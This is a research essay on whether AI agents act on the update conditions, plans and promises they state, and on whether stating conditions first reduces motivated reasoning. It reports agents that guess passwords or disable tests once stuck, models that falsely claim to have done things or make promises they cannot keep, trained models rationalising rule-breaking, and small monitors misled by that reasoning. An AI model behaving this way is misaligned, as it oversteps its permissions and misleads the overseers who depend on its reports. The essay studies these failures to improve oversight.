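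Most of the apparent mismatch came from the search. A player thinking about a hand mentions several moves, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the search often picked the wrong one. In about half of Haiku's answers, it found no decision. An overseer who has to extract an update condition from a paragraph of reasoning will make similar mistakes, and may accuse an agent of breaking a promise it never made. If the agent states the observation, the threshold and the action in separate fields, the overseer has much less to interpret.

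A fixed format helps only if the agent fills it in. DeepSeek-Reasoner wrote the decision line in 62% of its responses, so software should reject an answer that lacks one. The models wrote the line immediately before moving, with no new evidence in between, so the low mismatch doesn't show that an agent would keep to a condition it had stated an hour earlier.

Wang found the larger gap between the reasoning and the decision. In a further test, the model wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance at which staying in the hand would break even, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even point at 16.7%. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised if the difference was more than 5 percentage points. Haiku only called, matching the bet without raising, because the hand seemed marginal.

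Haiku contradicted its own rule in 11.3% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%. Haiku's contradictions made up about a third of its errors that Wang could classify, and the rest came from bad estimates of the chance of winning or from close calls. In 99.5% of the contradictions, Haiku chose a more cautious move than its rule required, whereas arithmetic mistakes would have made some moves too cautious and others too bold. In a separate comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its contradiction rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

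An update condition is also a rule with a threshold. Suppose the memory-leak agent has promised to leave the cache alone if memory grows by more than 50 megabytes in an hour, and it grows by 70. The agent could quote both numbers correctly, decide that the growth is "not clearly abnormal", and go ahead with the rewrite. An overseer who only compared the agent's action with its decision would see nothing wrong. It is safer to have software check whether the threshold has been crossed.

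### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied a simpler case, a small maze drawn in text. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers knew the best move from every square, so they could tell a mistaken belief from a bad choice. They also asked the model separately about the same maze, for example whether there was a wall to its left. They give three examples of the agent trying to walk into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked. The question may have prompted the model to notice a wall it had overlooked when it moved, so these examples don't prove that it ignored what it knew.

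Okcu and colleagues define the belief–action gap as

gap = expected value of the best action, given the belief − expected value of the action taken, given the belief

In the leak example, an agent that rewrites the cache while giving its theory an 18% chance of being right should expect to lose 5.2 hours (0.18 × 3 hours saved, minus 0.82 × 7 hours wasted). Leaving the cache alone neither saves nor wastes time, so the gap is 5.2 hours. If the agent gave its theory a 55% chance, the gap would be 1.5 hours. The measure distinguishes a serious lapse from a minor one, which a simple count of broken promises would not.

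In the maze task, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from the moves it chose. Letting the model reason before moving reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27 on their scale, but the beliefs they could read from its activity became less precise. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from the model understanding the maze better.

Belief reports helped a little in predicting later errors. In 46 decisions, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, asked what it believed, and recorded which move it favoured. When the model favoured a best move, they tried to predict whether it would switch to a worse one within the next three sentences. Adding the reported beliefs to a prediction based on behaviour raised its score from 0.273 to 0.334, where 1 is perfect. But the reports explained few individual mistakes. In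 66 of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six beliefs they checked stayed correct throughout.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested something closer to an update condition. They gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When asked, the agents called the results of a failing search useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 of the 284 right.

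Zhang and colleagues then added a rule to the prompt telling agents to stop and answer after five consecutive useless results. They compared cases at the same step in which every result so far had been useless with cases in which an earlier result had been useful. An agent that follows the rule should stop more often in the first group. When software enforced the rule by leaving the agent no other action, the difference was 33 to 37 percentage points in the four open models. When the rule was only in the prompt, the difference was 8 or 9 points in two of them, and the other two stopped less often in the first group than in the second. Showing three of the models a running count of useless results did not fix this.

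The researchers wrote this rule, and an agent might be more likely to follow a condition it wrote itself, but nobody seems to have tested that. Until someone does, an overseer who needs an agent to follow a condition should have software enforce it, although, as described earlier, the overseer then won't learn whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

Agents may also carry on because they have no acceptable way to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight frontier models coding tasks with a fault that only outside help could fix, such as source files the agent had no permission to change. For each fault, the researchers specified beforehand what evidence would show that the agent was stuck. The agents gathered that evidence in 98.6% of runs, but in a third of runs they kept going until they had used all 80 allowed steps. Some guessed passwords or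 disabled tests, and every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human cut the share of runs that used every step from 34.0% to 6.7%. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, and a few agents handed over problems that a retry would have solved. An update condition should therefore name both the action the agent will give up and one it can take instead, such as filing a ticket.

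### Plans that have to last

An agent may need to follow its plan for dozens of steps. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a way of planning, such as a fixed list of steps or a hierarchy of subgoals, and to write a plan. The agent then worked with the plan in view but was not forced to follow it. The researchers report that agents carried out the declared steps in order in 22% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks, though their detailed results include a figure of 12% for Gemma on software repairs. On a fourth benchmark, of web tasks, the figures were 42% to 68%.

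In simulated household tasks, agents kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of plans with six or seven. Longer plans have more steps to skip, but if agents were equally likely to carry out each step, the average would have fallen only from 41% to about 27%, rather than to 12%.

These figures depend on a strict test, in which one skipped step counts as a failure. The test is also hard to apply. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly about whether the agent had followed its plan, and the verdicts of the researchers' software matched theirs about as well. People can disagree about whether an agent has done a step such as "look for the mug", which is another reason to write conditions whose outcome anyone can look up.

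Success rose when software made the agent follow the structure it had declared. DeepSeek-V4 completed 92% of the household tasks with the best method, compared with 48% when it only had the plan in view. Part of the gain came from the best method trying several plans and picking the most promising result. A method that carries out a single hierarchical plan still reached 84%.

In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) studied agents playing Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. The agents kept a diary that included concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. The researchers checked 142 of these commitments, counting a partly completed one as half. Within ten turns, the agents had carried out between 48.2% and 65.8%, depending on the model. Some of the rest were late, since the overall score rose from 58% after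 ten turns to 63% after twenty.

The agents also checked how close each player was to winning only every 30 to 75 turns, although their instructions advised checking every 20. In 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the danger at least 20 turns before the end, and in 8 of them the agent never checked during that time. An agent can't reliably act on a condition such as "if a rival is close to winning, I will switch to defence" if it doesn't check whether the condition has been met.

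Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it in a simulated week, during which an agent had to keep up one activity and carry out other tasks when their cues arrived. The best agent, running on GPT-5.4, scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) proposes storing each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). It notes that many triggers sit in inboxes or dashboards, where an agent sees them only if it looks. An overseer can use the stored intentions to schedule these checks instead of relying on the agent to remember them.

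If an agent doesn't act on a condition, the overseer needs to know where it failed. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between holding an intention, recognising when to act on it, and acting. The memory-leak agent might have lost its condition when its software summarised a long history, it might not have noticed that memory was still growing, or it might have noticed and rewritten the cache anyway. A reminder would help in the first case, a scheduled check in the second, and only enforcement or a better model in the third.

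### A promise that every agent makes

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (November 2026), Kang, Hsu and colleagues asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. The models then chose between options in a case from a regulated field, and the researchers pushed back on the choice. The models promised strong compliance in all 5,760 runs. But in the standard set-up, Gemma 4 broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%.

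Those rates are low, but the promises didn't help identify the bad runs, because agents that broke the rules had promised compliance just as often as agents that kept them (a likelihood ratio of 1).

Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question might produce more varied answers, but they did not try one. Asking for an update condition is more specific, yet every agent might still give the same one, such as "If a manager asks me to skip the identity check, I will refuse and log the request." The answers would then be just as useless for predicting which agents will give in, but the overseer would have something definite to look for in the log afterwards.

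### Promises the agent has no means to keep

An overseer can reject some promises immediately. For example, a chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow". *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models make such promises, using 293 requests such as "Tell me when the CI run on my PR finishes" (a CI run is an automatic check of code). When four small open models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their responses either promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they had not. After allowing for false alarms from the checking software, the rate was at least 31.5%. The rate for the frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol, which also judged its own replies, was 4.4%.

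Telling the open models that they could not act between messages cut their failures to 25.0%. Telling them this made no difference once they had a scheduling tool, because some promised a reminder without using the tool to set one. Firm instructions to use the tool or decline helped somewhat, but made the models refuse more reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones worked better.

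An overseer can apply the same check to update conditions before the agent starts. If an agent promises to stop a rewrite when memory use grows overnight, the overseer needs to know whether the agent can read the memory graph, will be running overnight, and has permission to stop the job. If any answer is no, the agent can't act on the condition.

### A broken plan or a sensible change of plan

An agent may be right to depart from its plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight variations of its plan. A standard plan improved results, and periodic reminders of it reduced departures and also improved results. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. An overseer who punished every departure would therefore push agents to carry out bad plans.

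The *CivBench* score is the same whether an agent that planned to found a city forgot to do it or held back because it saw an enemy army at the site. A well-written condition would settle most such cases. For example, the agent could write that its settlers will found a city on a certain hill by turn 89, unless the map shows an enemy unit within three tiles, in which case they will return to the capital.

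If there is no city on turn 89, and the game's log shows an enemy near the hill and the settlers back in the capital, the agent changed its plan as it said it would. If there is no city and no enemy came near, the agent either forgot the plan or had a reason to change it that it didn't foresee. If the settlers marched past an enemy and founded the city anyway, the agent ignored its stated condition, but it would still get full marks if scored on completed plans.

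Agents will often have unforeseen reasons to depart from their plans, since no list of conditions is complete. The overseer can have the agent record what it has seen before departing from the plan, and keep the original condition on file. A reviewer can then check that the observation is real and that it came before the change, but must still judge whether it was a good enough reason.

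## Whether stating conditions first reduces motivated reasoning

The argument for asking early is that someone who already favours a conclusion can choose standards that it meets, often without noticing. Setting the standards before reaching a conclusion is meant to prevent this, because there is nothing to defend yet and loosening the standards later would mean contradicting a written record. On this view, the coding agent should say what counts as a table in use before it looks at the access log.

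The argument assumes that the reasoner has not already reached a conclusion when it sets the standards, and that the standards are clear enough that it can't reinterpret them afterwards. Psychologists can ensure the first by withholding facts from participants, but both assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

### People who chose their criteria in advance

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the man had, though they didn't think he was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same description. In another experiment, participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared.

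This finding is a close human parallel to stating a condition first, but it is shaky. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, repeated key parts of this research with a large sample and could not reproduce the bias, even with Uhlmann on the team. Men on average favoured the female applicant, and women had no consistent preference. The team did not rerun the experiment on commitment. The original bias may have been a chance result in a small sample, or attitudes may have changed in the fifteen years between the studies.

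The new sample suggests that criteria can still shift depending on who is applying. In the original research, people who changed the criteria to favour men considered themselves especially objective. In the new sample, people who considered themselves highly objective showed the reverse bias, choosing criteria that favoured the woman.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Ebersole reported in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019) and Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants read about two studies comparing children in day care with children cared for at home. One study assigned children to the two kinds of care at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Participants who saw the results straight away rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Prior beliefs had no such effect on participants who had to say which method they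 considered more valid before seeing the results.

The experiment also separated beliefs from wishes. Some participants believed that home care was better but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope that day care was just as good. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people favoured the method that gave the answer they hoped for, but in Ebersole's data they favoured the one that gave the answer they already believed. Commitment therefore removed a confirmation bias. Because the experiment found no motivated reasoning, it leaves open whether commitment reduces that too.

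A surprising result is a reason to suspect the method behind it, so some of the behaviour that commitment removed may look reasonable. But the result should also lower belief in the theory it contradicts. Suppose the memory-leak agent is 80% sure of its cache theory and thinks a test is equally likely to be sound or broken. A sound test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a broken one 50% of the time. If the test contradicts the theory, then by Bayes' rule the agent should lower its trust in the test from 50% to 34% and its belief in the theory from 80% to 63%.

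The agent makes a mistake if it lowers its trust in the test first and then uses the new figure to decide how much the result should count. Its belief would then fall only to about 70%, roughly the point at which rewriting the cache starts to look worthwhile. It would have used the same result twice, first to discredit the test and then, with less weight, to update its belief. An agent that used the 50% trust it had recorded beforehand would get the right answer. Fixing the standard in advance therefore does no harm here, and the agent can still trust similar tests less in future.

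### Imagining the opposite result, and expecting to explain

People can also correct for a bias after they have formed a view. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that asking people to imagine the opposite result worked better than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Imagining the opposite gives people a specific comparison to make, which a general appeal to fairness doesn't. After a test has gone against the memory-leak agent's theory, an overseer could ask the agent whether it would have trusted the same test if memory had stopped growing.

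Having to justify a judgment reduces bias mainly when people know beforehand that they will have to do it. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people thought more self-critically if they had to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they didn't know. They moved towards that person's opinion if they knew it, and put more effort into defending their own position if they had already stated it.

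These results suggest that an overseer should ask for conditions before the agent answers, and without revealing which answer the overseer prefers. But the psychologists tested related requests rather than requests for update conditions, and what works on people may not work on a language model.

### Models that reason towards what their training rewarded

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately produced motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning to train versions of it towards different kinds of answer. One version was rewarded for choosing a smaller immediate payoff over a larger later one, and others for patience, caution, risk-taking or compliance with harmful requests. The researchers then gave each version written principles that called for the opposite behaviour and had it reason before answering.

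As training progressed, the models broke the principles more often and wrote more elaborate justifications for doing so. In one case, the principles called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff. It argued that it might not need the money in a year and misread a principle about being helpful to support its choice. Another model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society because the resulting anger would raise awareness of racism.

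Motivated reasoning can mislead a reader even if it accurately records how the model reached its answer. Howe and Carroll distinguish faithful reasoning, which matches the process that produced the answer, from unmotivated reasoning, which doesn't work towards a predetermined conclusion.

The experiment gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The principles existed before the model saw the question, so it could not choose them to suit its answer, but it could still choose how to interpret them. "Greatest long-term benefit" leaves far more room for interpretation than a limit of 50 megabytes in an hour. However, a model can also ignore a numerical rule, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the poker study.

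The experiment also contains a rough comparison of different orders. In four of the five settings, the researchers prompted the model to state what it believed the correct answer was and then work through the principles. They also tried telling it to follow the principles without first asking for its own answer. The model then followed them more often on average, though in most settings it still did so less as training went on. This would be expected if giving an early answer biases the later reasoning towards it. But the second prompt was also stricter, so the order may not have caused the difference.

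### What the reasoning does to a monitor

Howe and Carroll then used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor to judge whether the trained model's answers followed the principles. It judged each answer once with the model's reasoning and once without. In every setting, further training increased the number of violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most two of about 60 answers, however long the training had lasted.

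The obvious solution is to use the better monitor everywhere, but it costs more, and developers often use small monitors for speed. Howe and Carroll point out that having the small monitor pass doubtful cases to a larger one may not help, because a small monitor persuaded by the reasoning won't flag the case as doubtful.

The count covers only cases in which the reasoning misled the monitor, so it doesn't show that monitors should never read the reasoning. All the trained models also came from one small, old model, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

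Still, the result suggests that update conditions can be useful even if they don't improve the agent's reasoning. The overseer can give the monitor only the condition, the observation and the action. If the memory-leak agent edits the cache after memory has passed the limit the agent stated, a small monitor can flag the edit without evaluating the agent's reasons. If the agent gives a reason for the exception, a larger model or a person can judge it separately.

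### First in the text, but perhaps not in the computation

A model's answer may already be fixed before it writes its conditions, even if the conditions appear first. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of this in three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. They classed the model's reasoning as motivated if it switched to the hinted option, and kept only cases where the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

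Probes trained on a model's internal activity, recorded after it had read the question but before it had written anything, partly predicted whether it would switch its answer. Given one case where the model would switch and one where it would not, a probe identified the switch 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a narrower test, which involved distinguishing answers that the hint had changed from answers that would have matched the hint anyway, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which was given all of the reasoning.

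The researchers also measured how accurately a probe could identify which option the hint favoured. For one model on one set of questions, a probe on the middle layers was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, not much better than chance midway through, and 95% accurate near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer, but the text doesn't show this.

A model reads the whole question, including anything in it that biases the model, before writing either its conditions or its answer. If the answer is already partly predictable at that point, the conditions may lean towards it even when the model writes them first.

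That objection is serious but limited. A probe that is right 65% to 82% of the time is far from showing that the answer was fixed. It may be detecting that the model is unsure about a question and therefore easy to sway, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on. They also cite research on multi-step arithmetic, where models seem to work out at least some answers as they write. The objection is strongest for questions that a model can answer immediately, and weaker when the answer depends on evidence the model hasn't seen. A coding agent that hasn't opened the access log can't already know what the log contains, though its instructions to free up space may already favour deletion.

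The experiments on people avoided this problem by withholding information. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants didn't know the applicant's gender when they chose their criteria, and Ebersole's didn't know the results. An overseer can do the same by asking for the conditions before giving the agent access to the log. This matches the human experiments more closely than asking for conditions and an answer in the same response.

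### Whether an early statement closes the inquiry

An early statement could also do harm by committing the agent to an answer it would otherwise have reconsidered. Mirtaheri and Belkin's findings give some reason for concern. They tested a hint from an expert, a hint in a data tag, and a hint presented as an answer the model had already given and now had to explain. The last kind produced the most motivated reasoning.

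*When Agents Commit Too Soon* examines agents that settle early. Llama 3.1 70B answered 100 questions by searching documents, ten times each, and the researchers compared the model's internal activity across runs at the fourth step. Runs with similar activity also tended to be similar in length, in large part because runs that had found the same documents went on to behave alike. But the activity was about as similar on questions that the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right, so an overseer can't take stable behaviour as a sign that the agent is correct.

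The researchers then told the agent, after its third step, to commit to a reasoning strategy. In comparison runs, they added either neutral text of the same length or nothing. The instruction reduced the variation in run length by 28% relative to the neutral text and by 15% relative to adding nothing, though the 15% reduction could be due to chance. The agent answered 90.8% of questions correctly with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither.

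The instruction made the agent somewhat more uniform but no more accurate. The researchers advise against using it because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation, though they measured no clear harm and never observed an agent rejecting evidence that would have corrected it.

Unlike this instruction, an update condition tells the agent when to leave its chosen path. The usual wording, "What would change your mind?", is risky because it presupposes that the agent has made up its mind, so the agent may pick an answer just to have something to attach the condition to. The overseer can avoid this by asking what the agent would need to see to choose each option. For example, before naming any cause, the memory-leak agent could write that it will rewrite the cache if memory stops growing with the cache off, and look elsewhere if it keeps growing. This commits the agent to a test and to acting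 on either result without requiring it to pick an answer first.

### Hiding the biasing fact

The overseer can remove a fact that biases the reasoning. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the models 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also asked each question without mentioning race or gender, to find out what each model would have decided without that information.

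The researchers measured each answer's distance from the blind answer in log odds. A distance of 1.34 means that the odds of a "yes" are multiplied or divided by about 4.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from its blind answer | GPT-4.1: distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
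| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind answers. The first three only partly reduced the models' preferences for particular groups. The redacted version removed any clear preference, but the answers were still far from what the models would have said if they had never seen the full version. The worst instruction asked the model to predict its own answer in a situation it wasn't in. Stating an update condition requires the same kind of prediction, and models are generally poor at it.

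The method that worked was to remove race and gender from the question, give it to a fresh copy of the model, and show the original model the copy's answer. Both models tested then mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions were closer to those made without race and gender than when they had no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models were less good at arranging this themselves. When they had instructions to ignore race and gender and a tool for questioning a fresh copy, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. A gendered pronoun revealed the person's gender in 78% of Qwen's requests and 33% of GPT-4.1's. It is safer for the overseer's software to remove the information and run the copy.

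Christian and Mazor also tested sycophancy, using 60 disputes in which the user was one of the parties. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. Showing it the verdict of a copy that didn't know which party was the user reduced the bias far more reliably, but some bias remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The researchers interpret this difference as knowing sycophancy, though the model may have combined the copy's verdict with its own biased one. Either way, the overseer can see both verdicts and ask about any difference.

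Self-blinding has better evidence than stating conditions first when the bias is known and comes from the prompt. If a manager has told the memory-leak agent that the cache is probably to blame, the overseer can show the same readings to a copy that hasn't been told this. But someone has to know which fact to remove, and that fact may be relevant, since the manager could have good reasons to suspect the cache.

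Self-blinding also can't remove a bias that comes from training. A fresh copy of a model that Howe and Carroll trained to prefer immediate payoffs would still prefer them. An update condition only has to specify an observation and a response, so no one needs to know where a bias came from. The two methods could be combined by having a blinded copy write the conditions and requiring the informed agent to follow them. That would reproduce Uhlmann and Cohen's arrangement, in which people chose the criteria before they knew whom the criteria would favour.

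### What a direct test needs

None of the experiments above randomly assigned models to state falsifiers before answering, so they can't settle whether doing so reduces bias. Christian and Mazor mention related earlier research in which a model explained possible sources of bias before it answered. They accept that such prompts can help, but argue that a model still can't forget what it has read. Two earlier results are also discouraging, since neither the instruction to think critically in *Martingale Score* nor Claude Code's own rules for a verdict did much to prevent bias.

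Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the same memory readings with one of two notes, saying that the manager suspects either the cache or the database. If the agent blames the cache in 70% of runs with the first note and 30% with the second, the gap of 40 percentage points measures how far the note sways it. The researchers would then repeat both versions, asking the agent to state, before it answers, what would change its mind, and check whether the gap shrinks.

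The experiment would need about 700 independent runs of each of the four versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 points to 30. That would be very large for a study of people but affordable with a model. The comparison runs should include a neutral request of similar length, in case any extra writing has the same effect. In another group of runs, the model should state its conditions before it sees the readings, to show whether withholding evidence matters more than the order of the text.

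A smaller gap wouldn't by itself show that stating conditions first reduces motivated reasoning. An agent that always blamed the cache would have no gap, so the researchers also need cases with a known cause to check that accuracy doesn't fall.

### What training could do to stated conditions

If stated conditions prove useful, developers may train models to write better ones. The effect on honesty depends on what the training rewards. The simplest method is to have a judge score the conditions, but that rewards whatever looks good to the judge, so a model could learn to write specific, checkable conditions that will never occur. Howe and Carroll warn, citing earlier research, that rewarding reasoning for seeming trustworthy can teach a model to hide a problem instead of removing it.

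Rewarding a model for keeping its promises has a similar flaw, because it can't break a promise whose condition is never met. Rewarding it for correctly predicting its response to changes that someone else chooses, as in the training by Zeng and colleagues, is harder to exploit because the model can't select easy cases. It could still raise its score by changing its behaviour to match its predictions, which is welcome if the behaviour is sensible but not if the model learns to ignore good evidence because it predicted it would.

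Leaving the stated conditions out of the reward doesn't guarantee that they will be honest. Howe and Carroll rewarded only the answer and its format, yet the model's reasoning still became motivated. If training rewards an agent for finishing its tasks, any condition that makes it stop reduces its reward. The agent may therefore learn to choose conditions that seldom stop it, even if nobody scores them.

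In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI both reported that models are becoming better at reasoning without writing it down, which limits how far overseers can rely on written reasoning. A condition that a model states in advance may also fail to reflect its actual reasoning, but the overseer can test it by supplying the observation it describes and checking whether the model changes its mind. Developers who train models on such tests should keep some kinds of test out of training. If a model's predictions are accurate only on the kinds it was trained on, it has learned to pass those tests rather than to report what its decisions depend on.
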